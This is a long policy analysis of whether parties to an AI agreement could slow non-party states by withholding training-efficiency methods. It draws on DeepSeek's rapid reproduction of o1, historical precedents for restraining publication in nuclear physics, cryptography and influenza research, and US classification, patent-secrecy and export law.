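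Some of this work was older than o1. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before the announcement, so it was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. (How far it also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models remains in dispute.)

Knowing that the approach worked may have helped more than any technical detail. Researchers had been trying several others, such as grading every step of a solution, and in January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* still called the effective use of extra thinking time an open question for the research community. Every rival could see from OpenAI's graphs which line of work deserved a large experiment. In the made-up example above, the graphs would have provided much of the information gained from the 100 small tests and 10 large ones. Nobody can know what would have happened without the announcement in autumn 2024, though,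 and DeepSeek might have reached the same result later anyway.

The reproduction was also cheap. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. BusinessToday's *DeepSeek Says It Trained AI for Just US$294,000, Shaking Up Global Tech* (2025) reports that the training took 80 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, after preparatory work on older chips. A non-party would need far more than eight H100s to do the same, but 512 chips is not many for a state.

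If non-parties rediscovered every secret in 130 days, secrecy would gain the parties very little. With g = 3 and h = 1.5, a 130-day delay in every method would set the non-party in the worked example back only about three months.

DeepSeek's 130-day lag probably understates the lead that parties to an agreement could keep. OpenAI must have had its method for some time before announcing it, so the real lag was longer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the usual lag between a leading model and its first equals at "a few months or years". DeepSeek also had a strong base model and one of the best teams outside the United States, and OpenAI was selling o1 and advertising its results. Parties to an agreement could keep a new method out of any product and say nothing about it, so a non-party would not know there was anything to look for.

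### Simultaneous discovery

Developers other than DeepSeek also followed o1. A Synthesis AI company blog describes several plausible reproductions after September 2024, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, presented a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had used reinforcement learning without a second model to judge the answers. All these teams knew about o1, so their work shows how fast developers can reproduce a result once they know it exists, but it doesn't show that anyone would have found the method at the same time without a hint.

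Independent discovery is nonetheless common in the history of science. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas thought this happened because an invention becomes likely once its ingredients are available. The ingredients of R1 were a good base model, a reinforcement learning algorithm and problems with checkable answers, and many teams had all of them by late 2024.

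How soon someone outside the agreement finds a method depends on the number of teams looking for it as well as their quality. Suppose n teams work separately, each with the same constant chance of success per month, and each would take m years on average to find the method. The first success then comes after m/n years on average. If ten teams would each take five years, the first finds the method in six months on average. Real teams read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so the first success would usually come later than this, but still well before a typical team would succeed.

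If one developer publishes a discovery, others don't have to make it themselves. DeepSeek released R1's weights and later put its paper through peer review at *Nature*. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, comments in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that "DeepSeek basically showed its hand" and that others can now verify and improve the algorithms. The parties to an agreement can therefore keep a technique secret only until a capable outsider finds and publishes it, and a developer that wants customers or recruits has good reasons to publish.

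### How much depends on practice

A state may have a full description of a method and still fail to make it work. The best-known argument for the importance of tacit knowledge is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The designers they interviewed from the American weapons laboratories had theory, computer programs and data from many explosions, but still relied on judgment, for instance about when to trust a calculation. Newcomers acquired that judgment by working alongside experienced colleagues.

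MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew on the early nuclear programmes. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943 and tested one in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its copy until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. If blueprints were all that mattered, both countries should have been much faster than Los Alamos. They also had to obtain uranium and make plutonium, however, which explains a good part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons, because anyone who started again would have to reinvent much of the skill.

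Parts of machine learning do resemble this. Training a large model means keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks. Meta reported (2024) 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, most of them due to faulty hardware. A team that has never handled such failures will waste a lot of computing time. Small settings can matter as much. When Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with one of its settings at the usual default of 0.95, but nearly caught up when they changed it to 1.0. Someone who did not know this could easily conclude that PPO works poorly.

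But machine learning differs greatly from weapons design. A copied training program runs exactly as the original does on the same hardware, whereas nobody can copy a machinist's skill with plutonium. Weapons designers could test a complete device only occasionally, and after 1992 American designers could not test one at all. A machine learning team can run dozens of small experiments a day, so it develops judgment much faster. Machine learning researchers also write down a surprising amount of their craft. For example, the advice about PPO's setting is in an appendix that anyone can download, though in a secretive laboratory it might have passed from colleague to colleague.

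Tacit knowledge is therefore a weak barrier against a state whose companies already train large models, as China's do. It is a much stronger barrier against a state that has never had a team training such models. Chip controls reinforce it there, because nobody can learn to run a large cluster without having one. A halt would also gradually erode the parties' own skills if their researchers stopped training frontier models, while researchers in a non-party kept practising.

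### When AI systems do the research

So far, shortages of chips and experienced people have limited rediscovery. AI systems could ease the shortage of people. Scher expects that by the time an agreement enters into force, AI systems may be doing a substantial share of AI research, or even all of it. He points out that these systems are trivial to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially when small enough to run on consumer hardware.

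Scher also notes that the leading companies are working to automate their own engineers' and researchers' work, but that humans remain important for now. He expects the share of the work done by AI to grow substantially within several years. Efficiency research may be among the easier kinds to automate. Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to work on any task whose results a program can check reliably, and a program can measure whether a new training method reaches the same loss with less compute.

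Caputo suggests that sufficiently automated research could resemble scaling, with companies using compute to produce innovations at a fairly predictable rate. An outside state's own progress would then depend less on how many experienced researchers it has and more on its chips.

A non-party without its own frontier company can still benefit from this by downloading open-weight models and running as many copies as its chips allow. R1 alone had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American, and the parties cannot recall any of those copies. Open models would probably be most useful to a state that already has something to work from. It could use them to implement published papers, repair a stolen training program or try a hundred variations on a rumoured method. It could then learn even more from an announcement like OpenAI's of September 2024 than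 was possible at the time. The models could also supply some of the engineering experience that a newcomer lacks.

AI agents would not supply the chips for large experiments, and every chip that runs an agent is unavailable for training. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, and that studies of automated research disagree about it. The value of secrecy depends heavily on the answer. If experiments are the constraint, extra research labour changes little, and a non-party with few chips stays near a factor of 1.5 a year. If labour is the constraint and AI systems double the pace of the non-party's research, its yearly factor becomes 1.5², or 2.25. The complete cut-off that gained the parties 2.6 years in the worked example would then gain them about nine months.

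## Holding back papers, code and model weights

A non-party's researchers, human or AI, can get much further if they start from published work, as DeepSeek's did. Reading a paper is legal and costs almost nothing, so restricting publication is the obvious first step. The parties could achieve part of this just by asking their own researchers to hold work back.

### How results become public

Machine-learning researchers usually post a paper on a public preprint server as soon as they finish it, then submit it to a conference. Peer review takes several months, and interested readers have already seen the work by the time it ends. Many researchers also put their code in a public repository. A company that releases a model often publishes a technical report, which can be anything from a full account of the training to a list of test scores. Some companies release the weights too.

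Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks disclosures by how much they make available. From least to most, they are a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code and a ready-made product. There are also levels in between. For example, authors can publish an algorithm but leave out the settings that make it work. The less they disclose, the more expertise a reader needs to reproduce the result.

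Hagendorff worried about people misusing finished applications, such as programs that write fake news, which is why he ranks a trained model above a detailed paper. A state that wants to train its own models cheaply might prefer the paper. Open weights come with a configuration file that describes the architecture, including the number and size of the layers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten launched AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, and outsiders who inspected its configuration files discovered that it was built on DeepSeek-V3. But the weights don't show how the developer chose the data, which settings it used at each stage of training or which experiments failed. A good technical report covers some of this. DeepSeek's original report on R1 had a section on failed approaches, including a search method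 borrowed from game-playing programs, so readers could avoid repeating those experiments.

Weights do offer something a paper cannot, since anyone who has them can skip pretraining or use the model as a teacher for distillation.

### Who still publishes

The leading American companies now reveal little about how they train their best models. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method out of its March 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research but few details of how it trains its models.

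Google was slower to restrict publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, that the company had made publishing harder. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers blocked some papers because they contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or made Gemini look bad beside its competitors. DeepMind replied, according to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new rules spare researchers wasted effort because they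 learn early what they can publish.

Newer companies never published much in journals. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), describes Stanford researcher John Ioannidis's study of all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation above $1 billion. His team counted papers on which a company's researcher was the first or corresponding author, and more than half of the companies had none. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, of whom eight had published five or more such papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work.

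Even those reports omit the figures an outsider would need to judge how efficient a method is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) found that developers disclosed least about their training data, training compute and the use and impact of their models. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what their outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

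Several companies that trail the leading AI developers still publish their methods in detail. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, Moonshot explained how it had adapted a new optimizer to keep training stable at that scale. The same year, Xiaomi released weights and a technical report for its MiMo reasoning models, and the French company Mistral described the reinforcement learning it used to train its Magistral models.

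Their openness has a commercial motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing weights and architectures, but won trust, recognition and users around the world. Companies that lead the field have less to gain from publishing. One researcher quoted by 许 calls the transformer paper a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of the technology and nobody paid for it. Commercial incentives therefore already push leaders towards the secrecy an agreement would require. A non-party's companies are more likely to be followers, so they have reasons to publish.

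That pattern may be changing in China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for "security and controllability". In October the government proposed export controls that could cover the weights of the most capable models. The following month, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reported that Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. In December DeepSeek published a framework with conditions for future releases, including restrictions on opening weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). These measures are mostly meant to prevent misuse, such as hacking. A company could withhold a dangerous model's weights and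 still publish the training method, which is what another developer would want to know.

### How far the open models lag

If the parties stopped publishing, a non-party could still learn from anyone who continued. The parties' restraint could therefore hold a non-party back only as far as those publishers lag behind the leaders.

Epoch AI estimated this lag for January to May 2026 with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the older closed one. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

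The true gap is probably somewhat wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. Tests of particular skills also show longer lags. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after finding six to ten months for earlier models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. DeepSeek estimated that its own V4 model lagged by three to six months, as reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*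 (2026).

Suppose the parties publish nothing, but a company outside the agreement finds every method four months after they do and publishes it at once. In the worked example, this delays the non-party by only about three months, or about five if the company takes seven months. Unless the parties can persuade or compel such publishers to stop, they cannot get most of the 2.6 years of delay that a complete cut-off could bring.

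The open developers' lag in capability doesn't exactly match their lag in know-how, because they also have fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that GPT-5, released the previous August, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the second figure speculative. The two models score 148 and 150 on the index, a difference within the margin of error. By the formula, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should need about 1.6 years to catch up even if every method leaks at once, or 11 months if g is 10. Moonshot needed less than six months. Distillation, tuning to the benchmarks or a poor estimate for GPT-5 might explain this, but Moonshot doesn't seem to have been short of good methods.

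The lag stayed short from 2023 onwards, even though OpenAI had already stopped describing how it trained its best models. But the company still sold access to those models, its staff could still change employers, and other leading companies, including Google, were still publishing. An agreement that also closed those routes might lengthen the lag, so the recent figures are a poor guide to what full restraint would do.

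The effect of holding back releases depends heavily on whether China joins the agreement. The highest-scoring open models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026 are Chinese. If China stays out, its companies can keep supplying everyone else, and restraint by the other parties delays the spread of know-how by only a few months. If China and the United States both join and both hold back, a state with no leading laboratory of its own would lose most of its supply of new open models. Singapore's flagship model is built on the open weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, so a halt to new releases would also affect countries that are not the parties' rivals.

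### Reviewing papers before publication

A general request not to publish sensitive work leaves each author to guess what counts. The alternative is pre-publication review, in which someone else checks the work first.

Scher proposes such a review as one way to verify a halt in research. Organizations and researchers would send their results to the agreement's verification authority before publishing if their permitted work is close to banned research, or if they have the skills and resources to do banned research. The authority would check that the work was not banned, perhaps with automated classifiers to save time. In high-risk areas, researchers would also have to stop working in public code repositories, where others can see a method long before a paper describes it.

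Legal research can still help a non-party, so limiting what non-parties learn requires a different test. Reviewers would have to estimate how much compute a method saves, whether it works for a state with few chips, and how soon that state would discover it on its own.

At DeepMind, the reviewers are the author's colleagues. They know the field but also have a commercial interest in the decision. A national authority would have to hire people with the same expertise. An international one would show each party's unpublished methods to officials from the other parties, which companies and governments would resist.

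Scher sets no deadline for a decision, but expects automated checks to be much faster than the ethics boards and regulators that review medical research. DeepMind's six-month embargo applies to every strategic paper, which avoids the need for a fine judgment about each one. In the worked example, delaying every method by six months sets the non-party back by a little over four months.

If reviewers refuse a paper, its authors could remove the sensitive parts, appeal, or deposit the paper with a dated record so that they still get credit if someone else publishes the idea. Cleared colleagues might be allowed to read it in the meantime. But by the time reviewers see a paper, the authors' colleagues usually know the result, and some of them may have changed jobs. Scher therefore also suggests that researchers register their plans before they start, though he acknowledges that nobody can reliably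 predict what a line of research will lead to.

Reviewers may misjudge even a finished result. The original 2017 transformer paper was mainly about machine translation, and the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Reviewers who withheld only methods with a tenfold efficiency gain could have tested the transformer on a small model, found a smaller gain, and approved the paper for publication.

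The optimizer Muon is a more recent case. Keller Jordan and his collaborators used it to set speed records for training a very small language model, then described it in a blog post in December 2024. They never submitted it to a journal. Two months later, Moonshot reported that Muon needed only about half as much compute as the standard optimizer in its own, larger experiments, and by July 2025 it had used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. A review system that covered only papers from leading companies would have missed Muon. If the system had covered everything, reviewers would have had to distinguish Muon from the many optimizers that looked promising on small models but never proved useful.

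A hypothetical example shows how hard that is. Suppose researchers submit 100 methods that have passed a small test, and ten of them will work at scale. Reviewers correctly stop eight of those ten, but also stop 18 of the 90 that won't work. They would then withhold 26 papers, most of them worthless to a non-party, and publish two valuable methods. Testing all 100 at 10²² FLOP each would remove the uncertainty, but would take 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the largest single training run permitted by the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under a halt, those tests would also be the kind of research that the agreement is meant to stop.

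### Fission, codes and influenza

Scientists have tried to restrain publication before, most famously in nuclear physics. In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realized that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists keep such results out of print.

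Joliot's group made the measurement and reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar results but asked their journal to delay publishing them, and British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot refused, pointing out that newspapers had already covered some of the American work. He also doubted that everyone would keep an agreement to withhold results. On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the modern value is about 2.5), and the Americans gave up the delay and published too. Two days after the second Paris paper, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

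A second attempt, in 1940, went better. Europe was by then at war, and journal editors sent papers on fission to a committee organized by the American physicist Gregory Breit. If the committee thought a paper dangerous, the journal held it until after the war but recorded the date it had arrived, so that its authors did not lose credit. The system started too late to stop a June 1940 paper on the discovery of neptunium, which pointed towards plutonium, but it kept later work on plutonium secret until 1946.

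Withholding one result may have slowed Germany's wartime nuclear project. In 1940 Fermi and Szilard kept back their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite himself and found too much absorption, probably because his sample was impure. The project then relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how far this set the project back.

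However, the lack of new papers was itself a clue. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own discovery. He noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing and that the physicists who used to write them were no longer publishing. In April he wrote to Stalin that this must mean secret work on a bomb. Soviet leaders already had reports from spies in Britain, so it is unclear how much Flerov's letter contributed to their decision to restart nuclear research later that year.

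American cryptographers had a looser arrangement. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new methods of encryption, which alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented.

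The NSA objected to few papers, and open research in cryptography continued to grow in the United States and abroad. The scheme's weakness became obvious in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

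The influenza case of 2011 to 2012 was about whether to publish a result without its method. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference that September.

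Nobody found a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously on Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. The researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted about a year, longer than the delay to the papers.

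The staged release of GPT-2 is a small precedent within AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. By August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and released their own version for about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Hagendorff noted at the time that other institutions were putting similar tools online, including Grover, a website from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence on which anyone could generate fake news. OpenAI did not try to hide its method, which it had described in a paper on the first day. The full model also turned out to be much less dangerous than some had feared, so the episode is weak evidence of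 what would happen with a method that a state badly wanted.

### Whether restraint is worth it

The best reason to hold work back is that a non-party must then recruit people, steal, copy from deployed models or pay for its own experiments, each of which takes time or risks exposure. Scher argues that if the groups capable of frontier research neither publish nor leak their methods, others can learn only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind the frontier. He expects most of the benefit to come at the start, because secrecy gives no continuing assurance that a hidden project hasn't made progress of its own.

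Joliot's refusal shows that one uncooperative group could undo everyone else's restraint within weeks, because the others had no reason to stay silent once the result was in print. Breit's committee succeeded by working through the journals, which every American physicist then depended on. Machine-learning researchers can publish without a journal, as Jordan did with Muon, so a modern committee would have to reach the researchers themselves, their employers and the sites that host their code. It would also have no hold over publishers in states outside the agreement.

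Flerov's inference would be harder to make about AI. He noticed a sudden silence in a field that had been publishing freely, whereas the leading AI companies have said little about their training methods for years and have commercial reasons for it. A foreign analyst would learn little from the absence of another paper on pretraining. The parties would give more away if a well-known group suddenly stopped writing about one narrow subject. They could hide that by applying the same embargo to a whole area, or by letting those researchers continue to publish minor work.

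Announcing a result while withholding the method is riskier. The advisory board wanted to do this with the H5N1 papers, and OpenAI did it with o1, whose announcement pointed rivals to the right approach. A review that deletes the technical details but leaves in the main result would protect much less than it appears to. The parties would also have to hold back the announcement and any product that could show customers that the method works.

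## Classification, secrecy orders and export law

Joliot could refuse Szilard's request for secrecy in 1939 because no law required it. Governments have since created powers to compel secrecy, and four in the United States might apply to efficiency know-how: ordinary classification, the "born secret" rule for nuclear data, secrecy orders on patent applications, and export controls. Lawmakers designed all four for other purposes, and a hypothetical example shows how badly they fit this one.

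Suppose an engineer at a private American company invents an optimizer that halves the compute needed for a large training run. The company paid for the work, and neither it nor the engineer has ever had access to classified information. It could keep the optimizer to itself, patent it, sell it abroad or publish it.

### Classification and the born-secret rule

Executive Order 13526 of 2009 governs ordinary classification. It lets an authorized official classify scientific or technological information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, but only if the government owns the information, controls it or had someone produce it. An official who had only heard about the optimizer could not classify it, however important it was. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly banned classifying private research that revealed no classified information, unless the government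 acquired a proprietary interest in the result. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes this ban.

Classification mainly binds people who have agreed to it. Government employees and contractors sign a secrecy agreement before they get access to classified information, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer. If the company consented, the government could classify the optimizer by buying the rights to it, and could cover later inventions by funding the company's research under a classified contract.

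Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain nuclear information is classified from the moment somebody creates it, with or without that person's consent. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*, this applies even to a student working from public sources. Anyone who passes the information on with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States commits a crime, and the Attorney General can ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. The government has rarely applied the rule to private work. In one of the few known cases, in 2001, the Energy Department classified privately generated information about a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex was developing.

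The act covers nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy, so it does not cover the optimizer. Zhang and Henderson think the act might apply to an open-weight model from which users could extract bomb designs, but that depends on what the model can reveal about bombs, not on how efficiently the developer trained it. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI methods born secret, and would struggle to define them. Nuclear data concern a few materials and devices, whereas "all data on the efficient training of neural networks" would include much of the published field and much ordinary mathematics.

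### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 binds private inventors, but only those who apply for a patent. Under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, in the U.S. Code, the Commissioner of Patents shows an application to the defence agencies if publication might harm national security. If the head of an agency believes that it would, the commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it without limit. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who deliberately discloses the invention can forfeit the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years.

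The government uses this power often. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Orders on private inventors, called "John Doe" orders, made up nearly half of the new orders in 2020 and 2021, 25 of the 125 in 2023, and none of the 356 in 2024.

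The company in the example can avoid the act by not applying for a patent. It may not want to apply anyway, because patent applications normally become public after 18 months. An engineer can also describe the optimizer in a blog post without dealing with the Patent Office. If a company wants both a patent and a paper, the agencies have to act quickly. Google filed its first patent application on the transformer on 23 May 2017 and posted the paper about three weeks later. In that time, an official would have had to recognize why a method for machine translation mattered to national security.

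The House Committee on Government Operations found that no one outside the agency could overrule the agency head's opinion and that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, though the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders over 40 years.

The committee's report also describes a copper-based paint that kept barnacles off Navy ships during the Second World War. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time. He said a patent application for it deserved a secrecy order because it would disclose the whole recipe. Years later, the Navy patented another antifouling paint without a secrecy order and advertised it for licensing. A closed AI model is somewhat like the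 barrel of paint, because customers can use it without learning how the developer trained it.

### Export law and fundamental research

Export law comes closest to covering the optimizer. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, apply to goods and to "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. A company that emails an unpublished training recipe to a firm abroad is therefore exporting it, and showing the recipe to a foreign colleague in the United States can be a "deemed export".

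Most technology that BIS has not specifically listed can go to most countries without a licence. Exports to companies on the bureau's Entity List are an exception, and BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to that list in January 2025. BIS can also list a new technology, or tell a single company in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for a particular export.

But the regulations don't apply to published information, which includes anything anyone can freely obtain from a library, an open conference or a website. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or security reasons. So the company in the example would need a licence to sell its unpublished optimizer to Z.ai, but could post the full method on a website where Z.ai's engineers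 can read it. In this respect, export law mostly restricts transfers that a company has commercial reasons to avoid anyway.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985, takes a similar approach to federally funded research. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel had concluded that universities accounted for very little of the technology leaking to the Soviet Union. The directive says that if national security requires control over fundamental research at universities and laboratories, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research, except as statutes provide, so the directive creates no intermediate category for research that is sensitive but unclassified.

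Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the directive was still policy, and the Pentagon did the same in 2010. No president is publicly known to have withdrawn it since, though one could do so without Congress's approval. The directive does not protect the company's optimizer, because the company paid for the research itself. When a university team applies for a federal grant, the directive tells the funding agency to consider classification before it awards the money, so the agency would have to guess which projects will produce an important insight.

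### What the courts have allowed

Congress could remove the exemption for published information, but the courts might strike down the change. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance (a "prior restraint"). In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

The government did win a prior restraint in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland had used public sources and interviews to write an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government admitted that the underlying science was public but objected to "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, relying on the Atomic Energy Act and the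 possibility that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could contribute to a nuclear war. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so it is a weak precedent.

The government would have a harder time stopping a paper on the optimizer. No statute covers the subject, and a method that halves the cost of training is several steps away from any disaster. A judge might be more sympathetic if the government could show that a particular model would enable mass killing and that the method would put that model within reach of a particular state.

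Two later cases concerned source code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences, that they faced no firm deadline and that courts could not review their decisions. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

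Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes computers do things, the court said the government's security interests must be weighed against the right to publish it. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

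A paper that explains the optimizer in English and equations probably has stronger protection than the program itself, so Congress might find it easier to defend a law that restricted only code. But such a law would achieve little, because a competent engineer or a coding model could write the program from the paper.

Secrecy orders on private inventors may be equally vulnerable. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) said they could be challenged as prior restraints, but knew of no such challenge that had reached a court.

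### The end of the controls on cryptography

Until late 1996 the United States regulated most encryption software as a munition. It generally allowed companies to export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Keys that short were very weak by then. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, used a network of university computers to break one in three and a half hours.

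The US government treated printed code more leniently than the same code on a disk, so supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages. American companies complained that they were losing sales. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's regulations at the end of 1996, then loosened the rules in stages. From January 2000, companies could sell encryption products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

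Controls on efficiency know-how would share some of the weaknesses of the export controls on encryption, because the know-how is easy to copy and capable developers abroad can produce their own. But companies would have less reason to fight controls on know-how. American software companies wanted to put strong encryption in products for customers everywhere, so the encryption controls cost them money every year. An AI company can sell access to a model without revealing how the model was trained, and usually prefers to keep that secret. Chip controls would also reduce the damage from leaks, because a training method is of limited use to a state without chips, whereas foreigners could run an encryption program on an ordinary computer.

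Export controls on cryptography delayed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, but they also weakened security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, which allowed attackers to break into supposedly secure connections.

### Current law in the United States, China and the European Union

The first American export control on model weights came in January 2025, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought that no existing model met the criteria. The control did not cover published weights, or closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful open model. It also did not necessarily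 cover a model's architecture or supporting code, so a company could have exported much of its know-how without the weights.

The Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the regulation that formally replaced it on 19 November 2026, which contains no control on model weights. The new regulation restricts advanced chips destined for data centres that rent out more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s, to Chinese companies. This may reduce what Chinese companies can do with a leaked method, but it doesn't restrict the method itself.

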